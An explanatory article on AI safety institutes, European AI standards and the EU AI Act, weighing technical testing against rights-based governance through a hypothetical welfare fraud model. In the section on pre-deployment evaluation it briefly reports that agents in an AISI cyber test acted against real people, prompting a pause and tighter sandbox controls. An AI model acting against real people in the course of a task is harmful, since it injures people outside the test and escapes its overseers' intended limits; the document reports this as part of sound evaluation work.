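# AI safety institutes and technical standards in AI governance, and the charge that they displace human rights

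## Technical governance and rights-based governance

In technical governance of artificial intelligence, specialists test and measure what AI systems can do, agree on specifications for how developers should build and check them, and advise governments on what they find. Rights-based governance starts from legally protected rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing, and makes whoever builds or uses a system answerable to the people it affects. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines the two approaches. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe it as a hybrid of product safety law and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the mixture can fail if it ignores the structural differences between those traditions. Some critics go further and say that technical governance is displacing rights-based governance.

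### The technical instruments

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the usual subjects of safety evaluations: misuse in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology; the capacity to act autonomously; and the strength of safeguards. An evaluator might give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The test itself does not permit or forbid anything, though a law can attach a consequence to the result and a regulator can act on it.

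A technical standard is a document that sets requirements or methods for a product, process or organisation. The EU's regulation on standardisation adds that a recognised standards body must have adopted it and that compliance is not compulsory. Standards cover subjects as different as Wi-Fi and how a company should manage privacy risks. Parliaments do not vote on standards, and ignoring one is not in itself illegal. However, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) notes in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) that firms often need to follow standards to compete at all, and that states sometimes make them mandatory or accept them as evidence of lawful conduct.

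Conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the requirements that apply to it. In the AI Act, these are the requirements for "high-risk" systems, which a company may sell only under certain conditions. The European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, provides for outside bodies that test, certify and inspect. Often, though, the provider does the check itself. The provider is the company or authority that develops the system and markets it under its own name. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, point out that many providers can declare that they comply and put the system into service without independent verification. A regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority, has the different job of investigating suspected breaches, and can have a system withdrawn from sale.

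An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced models, researches their risks and advises government. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Several such bodies now have other names, but the term is still used for all of them. Araujo and colleagues count the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the early institutes, which could tell a minister that a model was dangerous but could not order its developer to withhold it.

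### The parts of a rights-based approach

The standard statement of the rights-based approach comes from development aid. United Nations agencies had each been using their own version until 2003, when they agreed on a common one in *The Human Rights Based Approach to Development Cooperation*. It identifies *rights-holders*, the people with valid claims, and *duty-bearers*, the states and other actors obliged to meet those claims. Everyone holds the rights without discrimination and is entitled to "active, free and meaningful" participation in decisions. Duty-bearers are accountable for observing the rights, and if they fail, the person wronged can seek a remedy from a court or another adjudicator.

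Under the statement, a programme that advances human rights only incidentally does not necessarily count as rights-based. By that measure, a bias test that happens to benefit a minority would fall short unless someone had a duty to act on the result and the people affected had some way to insist on that action.

### A welfare office and its fraud model

A hypothetical city welfare office buys a model to score benefit claims for suspected fraud. The office sends high-scoring claims to an investigator and suspends payment during the investigation. Three professionals review the arrangement.

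The tester wants to run the model. How many honest claimants does it flag, and how many frauds does it miss? Do the errors fall more heavily on women, foreign nationals or disabled people? Does a score jump when someone changes an irrelevant detail, such as the spelling of a street name? Does the accuracy in last year's data hold up on this year's claims? (An AI safety institute would probably never run these tests, since its business is general-purpose models at the frontier. A university, a consultancy or the provider would.)

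If the AI Act classes the model as high-risk, a standards auditor will use the provider's file to check whether it has kept a risk management process going over the system's whole life. The auditor will also check whether the provider set its metrics and thresholds before testing and considered vulnerable groups, as the European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires. Other checks cover whether the instructions tell the office what the model cannot do, who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, and by what criteria. The auditor can do all of this without forming a view on whether a welfare office should score its claimants at all.

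A human rights lawyer would ask which law allows the benefits office to profile people who have asked for help, and whether random checks would catch as much fraud with less intrusion. The lawyer would also ask where the data came from and whether claimants provided it for some other purpose. Other questions concern whether flagged claimants are told of the flag and the reasons for it, whether they can reply before their payments stop, and who has the power to restore the payments. The lawyer would want to know whether anyone consulted claimants before the office bought the system. A commentary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires only a narrow class of users, including public bodies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, so the lawyer would ask for that assessment too.

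All three care about differences in error rates between groups. The lawyer's other questions are mostly about the office and would remain even if the model were perfect. The provider's risk file would not settle them either, because Article 9 limits it to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. For example, the office decides whether to stop payment before anyone has heard the claimant.

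The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, suggests that this gap matters. In *The EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Zsolt Ződi (2024) argues that a malfunctioning algorithm was not the main problem, and points instead to the misuse of sensitive data, breaches of the rules on automated decisions and failures of fair procedure. A tester looking only at accuracy could have missed most of this, but a lawyer without the tester's figures might never discover that a model treats two groups differently.

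### Managing a risk and protecting a right

The AI Act defines risk by two quantities, the probability of harm and its severity, and leaves open how to combine them. The most familiar way is to multiply. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write the result as a sum over every harmful event that might occur:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

E stands for one such event, P(E) for its probability, and s(E) for how badly it would hurt people. A risk manager estimates the risk, takes measures to lower it, and stops when the remaining risk is tolerable. Article 9 follows the same sequence but doesn't prescribe the formula. The provider must identify risks, adopt measures against them, and reduce the "residual" risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Oxford commentary calls this the language of product safety, "not a bill of rights".

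Total expected risk can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the fraud model scores 100,000 claimants a year and wrongly flags 500 of them, spread evenly, so that everyone runs a 0.5 per cent risk of losing several weeks' income. The provider retrains the model and wrong flags drop to 250. If every wrongful suspension is equally severe, expected risk has halved. But if 150 of those 250 flags fall on a minority of 10,000 claimants, who previously received 50, their risk has tripled to 1.5 per cent. The total alone would not show this, but a conscientious risk manager would look for it, since the Act lists harm to fundamental rights among the risks to manage.

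The answer also depends on which event the probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a harm can be very unlikely in any single interaction and still be very likely to happen to somebody over a year. In the example, the office is almost certain to make at least one wrongful suspension, even though the risk to each claimant is low.

Under rights law, an authority that interferes with a right must justify the interference. *Article 52* of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, as published by the EU's rights agency (FRA), sets the conditions. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve a recognised public interest or protect the rights of others. A limit must meet all of these conditions, so if no law authorises the office to profile claimants, a very low error rate does not make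 the profiling lawful. The claimant who lost her income can demand a justification whether she is one of 500 people affected or the only one.

Rights lawyers make trade-offs, as risk managers do, since proportionality is a kind of weighing and courts grade how serious an interference with a right is. Gasiola and colleagues think the two methods are compatible if regulators consider severity before probability, so that they do not dismiss a grave harm because it is unlikely. The harder disagreement is over what can excuse the harm that remains. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an EU-funded standards forum, Anita Prinzie gives the example of a student whom an admissions system wrongly rejects. She writes that benefits elsewhere typically cannot compensate for infringing the student's right to education, and that engineers have many methods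 for setting an acceptable safety risk but lack such methods for rights.

Both camps use the word "proportionality", which adds to the confusion. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) is about how much testing the law can justifiably demand of developers. The burden there falls on a company, rather than on the claimant as in the welfare case.

Product rules and human rights also differ in timing. Product rules say in advance what a maker must do, usually with measurable limits. Ződi gives the example of toy safety rules, which set limit values and prohibit certain substances. "Thinking in human rights is always thinking in cases," he writes, and the content of a right such as non-discrimination emerges afterwards, from argument over particular facts.

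### The case for technical bodies

That difference in timing is also one of the best arguments for technical bodies. A court usually hears the welfare claimant's case after she has missed her rent. A test before launch might have prevented the suspension, and it also protects people who would never have sued. Ződi has doubts about the AI Act, but he too rejects the idea that regulators should only react.

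Another argument for the institutes is their expertise. Few judges or legislators can examine a frontier model, and if nobody in the state can, it must rely on what the developer says. Araujo and colleagues credit the early institutes with hiring some of the field's best-known researchers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. They also think that government status helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models, since companies know that refusing could lead to tougher enforcement. Their small size and narrow mandate let the institutes move quickly in a field that changes much faster than ordinary policy. On this view, the lack of regulatory power is partly an advantage, because an institute that doesn't allocate budgets or decide on benefits can skip much of the procedure that such decisions rightly require.

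Shared methods also let governments that disagree about privacy law compare results from the same test. Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as a common language for officials in different countries. OHCHR similarly says that devices and networks would not work together across borders without standards. Some standards serve rights directly. OHCHR's examples include rules that make websites usable for disabled people, and the web error code 451, which shows that a page is unavailable for legal reasons and so makes censorship easier to see and contest.

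Supporters of testing models before release also argue from scale. A single model may underlie thousands of applications. Supporters believe a safeguard at the training or release stage can reduce misuse in all of them, according to an essay critical of the approach published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

A right to equal treatment by a machine is hard to enforce if no one can inspect the machine, because legal claims depend on facts. A claimant who alleges discrimination needs to know how often the model flags people like her compared with everyone else. Necessity is also partly an empirical question, because no one can tell whether random checks would be enough until someone has measured how well the model works.

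### The displacement charge

Critics charge that technical governance displaces rights when it becomes the main form of governance, though few dispute that somebody should test AI systems. The charge takes three independent forms, concerning content, venue and agenda. For example, opening every standards meeting to the public would address the complaint about venue but not the one about content.

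The charge about content is that rights change their meaning when engineers turn them into requirements. On this view, equal treatment becomes a permitted gap between error rates, and a fair hearing becomes a field in the documentation. Smuha and Yeung ask what a "risk to fundamental rights" is and how a software firm should decide how much of it is acceptable. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, users of EN 18228, a new European standard on AI risk management, must set criteria for when a possible violation, such as discrimination or an intrusion on privacy, is acceptable. Critics fear that a provider that meets a numerical threshold will assume it has done enough to protect the right. Yet *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a guide to the overlap between the AI Act and data protection law, concludes that meeting the Act's requirements is rarely enough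 to satisfy data protection law.

*Venue* is about who decides, and where. Parliaments debate in public and courts give reasons, but Smuha and Yeung argue that the AI Act places great power in private standards bodies, whose procedures they find hard to call democratic or transparent, and in providers who assess themselves. They contrast this with data protection, where public authorities usually publish draft guidance for comment before finalizing it. The Knight essay adds that companies that build AI know their own systems but lack independence, and that much of the knowledge needed to prevent harm lies outside them. A welfare claimant, for example, might know what a suspended payment does to a household but have no way to take part when a committee sets the threshold.

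The *agenda* charge concerns attention and money, and is aimed mainly at the safety institutes and the movement around them. The campaign group Access Now, in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, says that a focus on "speculative risks" distracts from the real harms of AI, and names surveillance and online gender-based violence among the abuses that are ignored. *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, written by human rights advocates for Just Security, says that talk of existential risk has shifted the debate away from harms that people already suffer, including AI tools in social welfare that threaten access to essential public services. Araujo and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the institutes, record a milder criticism, that the institutes may neglect fairness and bias by specialising in the dangers of advanced models.

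## What AI safety institutes do

The safety institutes, the main target of the agenda charge, grew out of a British task force. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus government work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave".

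All three were government bodies with technical staff, and they focused on safety as governments had defined it in a joint declaration at Bletchley Park. Those governments were worried about people misusing the most capable models and about losing control of the models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Araujo and colleagues defend this narrow focus by arguing that ordinary agencies can handle AI in their own sectors. Under that division of labour, another agency is responsible for the welfare office's fraud model, so the argument depends on how well that agency does the job.

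Evaluations are central to the institutes' work and inform their research, their work on standards, and their cooperation with industry and other governments. Some of the research concerns *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Institutes also fund outside researchers. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects in a grant programme for AI alignment research, to which it and its partners have committed £27 million.

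The EU AI Office does much of the same work. It has a safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. Araujo and colleagues nevertheless leave it out of the first wave because it is also a regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can, through the Office, demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine developers that refuse access. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, see this as a direct link between technical evaluation and enforcement.

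### A pre-deployment evaluation from start to finish

In 2024 AISI was the only first-wave institute to have published substantial work on concrete evaluations, and its practice is still the easiest to follow. AISI cannot compel developers to take part, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained promises of early access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kore and Dhawan. Later agreements are more specific. Microsoft's, from May 2026, covers tests of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, and by the end of the year had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

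AISI is selective about what it tests. It said in October 2024 that in its first year it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models on general capabilities.

The developer then lets the institute use the model before customers can. The version may not be final. In 2025, for example, AISI tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kore and Dhawan quote a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that small changes to a product built on a model can change its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Testers who probe safeguards may also need more access than customers get. The lawyer Tom Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers have given AISI "deep system access" for this work. Open-weight models need no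 such arrangement, because anyone can download them. AISI has tested Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An institute must also choose which dangers to test for. Over two years, AISI's tests covered the usual subjects of safety evaluations and also models' influence on people, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI argues that a state body has an advantage in making this choice because it can draw on national security information. A university laboratory would not normally know which step in an attack is giving a hostile group trouble, and testing whether a model can help with that step is more useful than testing its knowledge of general chemistry.

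Institutes test models in several ways. In some tests, they ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. In *red-teaming*, experts try to get the model to produce harmful output despite its safeguards. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. These tests can be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most of its work only after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

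An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person do something, compared with the tools that person already has:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the usual tools

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers give a laboratory task to 200 volunteers. If 12 of the 100 with a search engine succeed and 30 of the 100 with the model do, the uplift is 18 percentage points. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. Such studies are hard to design well, and the US centre is still working out how. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on draft guidance. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, and "SI" stands for super intelligence.)

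After the tests, the findings go to the developer and the government. In CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes the purpose as finding and fixing vulnerabilities before a system is in wide use. Fixing them is up to the developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a parliamentary inquiry by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the company's assessment of safety differs from the public one.

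AISI publishes only part of what it learns. The trade association techUK (2024) reported early on that the institute would withhold detailed results and methods so that nobody could manipulate the tests. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to pass, and a full account of a successful attack would show others how to carry out the next one. AISI has since become more open, publishing evaluations of named models, a report on trends across its tests, and its testing software, Inspect. Canada's institute favours publishing enough for readers to understand and trust a result while withholding hazardous details (ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). None of these publications certifies a model as safe, and AISI does not claim to certify safety.

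### Budgets and powers

The institutes differ more than their shared label suggests. The table below uses budget figures that Araujo and colleagues compiled in 2024. Some figures cover setting up a body and others cover running it for several years, so they give only a rough idea of relative size.

| Body | Place in government | Funding, as reported in 2024 | Main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
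| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | Directorate of the science ministry | £100 million until 2030 | Evaluations, research, international coordination | None; relies on voluntary agreements |
| US: the centre now named CAISSI | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | $10 million for 2024–25 | Testing and research with industry, guidance | None at its founding; voluntary agreements |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission, under the AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine |
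| Japan: AI Safety Institute | An agency of the economy ministry | Unclear | Evaluation methods and standards | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Existing research centre with a new role | $37 million to set up in 2022 | Research and testing methods | None reported |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | C$50 million | Evaluations | None reported |

Staff figures are less complete. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. The government renamed it and narrowed its remit in February 2025. The American institute had around a dozen people in 2024 and has changed its name twice since. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

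South Korea and India came later. Korea was a founding member of the institutes' international network in November 2024, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. India was still consulting the public about an institute when *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reviewed the field. Araujo and colleagues expected that a second wave of institutes might pursue the benefits of AI alongside safety, which could appeal to developing countries. They noted that discussion in India was mostly about health, education and agriculture. An institute built around those concerns would probably examine systems much more like the welfare office's model than anything AISI tests.

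Money and access also affect who develops the tests. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to develop evaluations and most other countries to adopt them. Japan had already announced that its institute would do no research and development. A country in that position relies on a foreign institute to decide which dangers to test for. The division is now slightly less sharp, since the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes also publish on evaluation methods.

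Britain's formal powers are weaker than AISI's reputation might suggest. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think the institute has been highly effective but stress that it depends on developers' goodwill. The parliamentary committee found that companies have no duty to report incidents to the government, and that the government has no adequate power to stop a release. Whether that goodwill has held up in 2026 is part of a separate dispute about who controls the institutes.

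### From test methods to standards

An institute without legal powers can still influence developers by defining what a good test is. The American institute had a head start because NIST has written technical guidance for decades. According to Iyer, Japan modelled its AI guidelines on NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The EU's AI Office has a more direct role, overseeing the drafting of standards that fill in the details of the AI Act.

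In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) proposes three models for how institutes could work on standards across borders. She rates each for responsiveness (keeping up with the technology), legitimacy (wide participation and endorsement) and expertise.

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
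|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024, all broadly aligned with the US | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The AI committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

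In the first model, the institutes would write standards themselves and could later submit them to ISO and IEC. In the second, American and Chinese experts would negotiate a safety baseline, probably in private, and other countries might follow because the two largest AI powers had agreed. In the third, the institutes would only advise. Each country has one seat in ISO, which its national standards body usually holds, so an institute would have to work through that body or get one of its own experts nominated to a working group. The committee had 39 participating members in August 2024, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, but it typically revises its standards only every five years. Fort also complains that most of them are behind a paywall, and suggests that institutes could make standards more widely available because they don't rely on income from selling documents.

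These ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, but the trade-off behind them is plausible. A small club of allies can move quickly because it leaves most of the world out. Her choice of safety thresholds as the example for the club is awkward, because thresholds, unlike a shared vocabulary or an incident form, decide how much danger other people have to live with, and the club is the model with the lowest legitimacy. She reasons that a threshold reflects an appetite for risk, which like-minded governments are more likely to share. She also expects the institutes to represent the public interest, but critics who object to where technical governance takes place would want to know how the public instructs the institutes.

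The institutes have so far built a network that looks most like the first model. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, with Britain as coordinator. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also founded institutes but are not members. India is not a member either.

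The network's first best-practice document appeared in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions industry leaders and civil society organisations among those present. The best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, such as firms that test a model for a company thinking of adopting it. It covers how to run existing tests that software can grade. It says evaluators should define why they are testing and what they mean to measure before they pick a benchmark, which is a ready-made set of test items. They should avoid benchmarks that every good model now passes or whose answers a model may have seen in training.

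The precision of a test result also depends on the number of questions. The usual margin of error for a success rate *p* on *n* independent questions is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that gets 40 per cent on 50 questions could therefore have a true rate from roughly 26 to 54 per cent. With 800 questions, the range narrows to about 37 to 43 per cent. When two models are ranked on a short test, the difference between their scores may be due to chance.

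Much of the guidance concerns *elicitation*, getting a model to show what it can do. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look harmless, so an evaluator testing the upper limit of a capability may need to adjust the prompts over several runs and document each change. When evaluators compare models, the scoring must stay the same even if the prompts differ. When another AI model does the grading, evaluators should check a sample of its grades against human grades.

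The network also warns that automating a test can distort it by "unintentionally privileging proxy measures" over what the evaluator wanted to know. This warning from the testers is close to the critics' complaint about content. Yet the problem easily returns in the same document, which advises evaluators to consider the client's business objectives. It gives the example of a hiring tool, which a firm might set either to miss few strong candidates or to let few weak ones through, but a rejected applicant could not learn from either setting whether the tool treats people like her fairly.

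The document does not cover red-teaming, agents, uplift studies, the interpretation of results, or tests of how a model tends to behave as opposed to what it can do. The network plans to work on agents next. Singapore's institute has taken up testing whole systems, in which the model is only one component, in environments that resemble actual use. Such testing is closer to the situation of a welfare claimant, who deals with an office and its procedures as well as a model.

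Fort noted in 2024 that AISI would need a wider mandate to take on standards work. In September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, and AISI followed with a plan in October. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some dangers now arise during a model's development. AISI wants to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

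That restraint probably helps AISI keep the cooperation it depends on, and engineers who have tested frontier models for three years are well placed to say which controls work. But the restraint leaves open who decides how much risk is too much. The parliamentary committee, which reported five weeks after AISI published its plan, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first. It wants the government to make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

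## How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

The formal standards that AISI hopes to inform are voluntary too. But a legislature can reward companies for following a standard, a customer can demand it in a contract, and a court can use it to measure reasonable care. The European Union has built a procedure around legislative rewards, and the AI Act depends on it.

### Essential requirements and technical detail

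The procedure goes back to the "New Approach" to product law, which Europe adopted in 1985. The European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman that legislation under this approach sets only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to European standards. A law might require, for example, that toys for small children have no parts a child could choke on. The standard then gives the dimensions of a test cylinder, and any part that fits inside is too small. Legislators don't have to agree on the cylinder, and engineers can revise it without a new law.

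The AI Act follows the same pattern. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety.

The EU AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, which makes its technical details harder to delegate. People largely agree on what a physical harm such as choking is, but Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure. Whoever supplies the figure, or the method for choosing it, helps decide how many honest claimants a welfare office's fraud model may flag.

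### From request to citation

By late October 2026, only one AI Act standard, EN 18286, had completed the procedure. It describes how providers can set up a quality management system, the internal rules and records a company uses to keep its products up to the required level.

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission, and the standards bodies may decline it. The Commission sent its first AI request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final text. The request lists the articles of the Act that the standards should cover, including those on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and quality management.

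CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts write the standards and try to reach consensus. According to the Commission's reply, seven of its officials were registered as observers. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they do not draft or vote. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on their progress and on who is taking part. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts together. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

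A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, when anyone may comment. The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to the national members in October 2025. Germany's enquiry ran until 20 April 2026, and the German edition of the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was on sale from €149.80. The national bodies then vote. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the standard was adopted on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. Companies could then buy and follow EN 18286, but it had no legal effect under the AI Act.

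Whether a standard acquires legal force depends on the Commission, which assesses the finished text. The Commission sometimes hires outside consultants to do this, but for the AI Act it chose to rely on its own staff, who use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, avoid interpreting the law, and set requirements for the product rather than the company that makes it. EN 18286 fits the last criterion badly because it covers quality management, which is something a company does, but Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system.

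If the standard passes, the Commission adopts a decision citing it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. A claimant or a rights group has no such power and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

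### What a provider gains

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. A system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. In practice, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the Commission's FAQ.

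The presumption extends only to what the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. If the maker of the fraud model follows it, a regulator must start by assuming that the maker's quality management is adequate, but need not assume anything about how accurate the model is or how it treats foreign nationals.

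A provider may also ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, which is why lawyers still call the standard voluntary. But the provider must then work out for itself what the Act requires and convince a regulator that its interpretation is correct, so most companies will probably find it cheaper to buy the standard.

Standards can also affect who checks a system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and some systems that control access to public services, as summarised on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Providers check nearly all of these systems themselves. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently involve outside assessors, according to the recitals of the 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex. Even the provider of a biometric system can choose to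 assess it internally under Article 43 if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the checking procedure for that product. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. A manufacturer that takes this option must now also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. So for these manufacturers and for biometric providers, applying a cited standard can replace an independent check. The provider of the fraud model could assess itself even without a standard from JTC 21.

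### When the Commission can write the detail itself

The Commission can adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission can do so only if the standards bodies have refused a request, missed its deadline, delivered something that does not comply with the request, or produced standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The Commission must also have cited no standard covering the same requirements and not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

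Common specifications are more public in origin than standards. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text. Common specifications are also harder to ignore, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The condition about fundamental rights seems to work only before citation, which makes it a weaker safeguard than it looks. If the Commission learns that a cited standard protects people badly, it would apparently have to withdraw the citation before it could write a replacement.

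The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines by the end of August 2025, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Two rulings on what a standard is

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed rock that swelled under a building and damaged it. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such material. The Court of Justice first held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law.

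The Court relied partly on the role of the Commission, which requests the standard, must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring", and must confirm that the final text complies with the law before citing it. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the rock was good enough under the contract of sale, so a company can satisfy a regulator by following a standard and still lose a contract claim brought by a customer.

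In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell these documents. The Court ruled against the Commission, holding that the public had an overriding interest in disclosure because the standards were part of EU law and had legal effects.

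The two rulings bring the standards closer to ordinary law, and the dispute is now about how close. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if standards are law, the public should also be able to see the committee's minutes and working documents. The European Commission disagrees. It says that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, and that it must refuse requests for them where disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. This is a plausible reading, since the judgment was about finished standards, but it means the public has no right to read a standard while the committee is still writing it. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration when it closed the group's complaint in November 2026, though it asked for more transparency.

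### Whether private bodies are making law

The constitutional objection follows almost directly from *James Elliott*. If a cited standard is part of EU law, an unelected private committee has written part of that law. EU lawyers often connect this objection with *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment in which the Court held that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion.

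The Commission answers that it decides what to request, monitors the drafting, and makes the final decision on citation. Since 2016 it has tightened its procedures by revising the template for requests and writing guidance for its officials. It has also moved citations from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part. On this account, the committee only proposes a text, which gets its legal effect from a public authority.

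The Commission can reject a standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. Some companies hoped to use this existing global standard to satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but the Commission judged it unsuitable because its aims and its definition of "risk" differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company can include lost contracts or a damaged reputation. In the AI Act, risk means harm to people. A company could manage risks to its business very well and still neglect harm to the welfare claimant.

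But the Commission's power to refuse a standard gives it less control than writing one would. It calls standardisation "a private, independently operating activity" and accepts that it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Refusing a standard is also harder when companies have already waited years for it.

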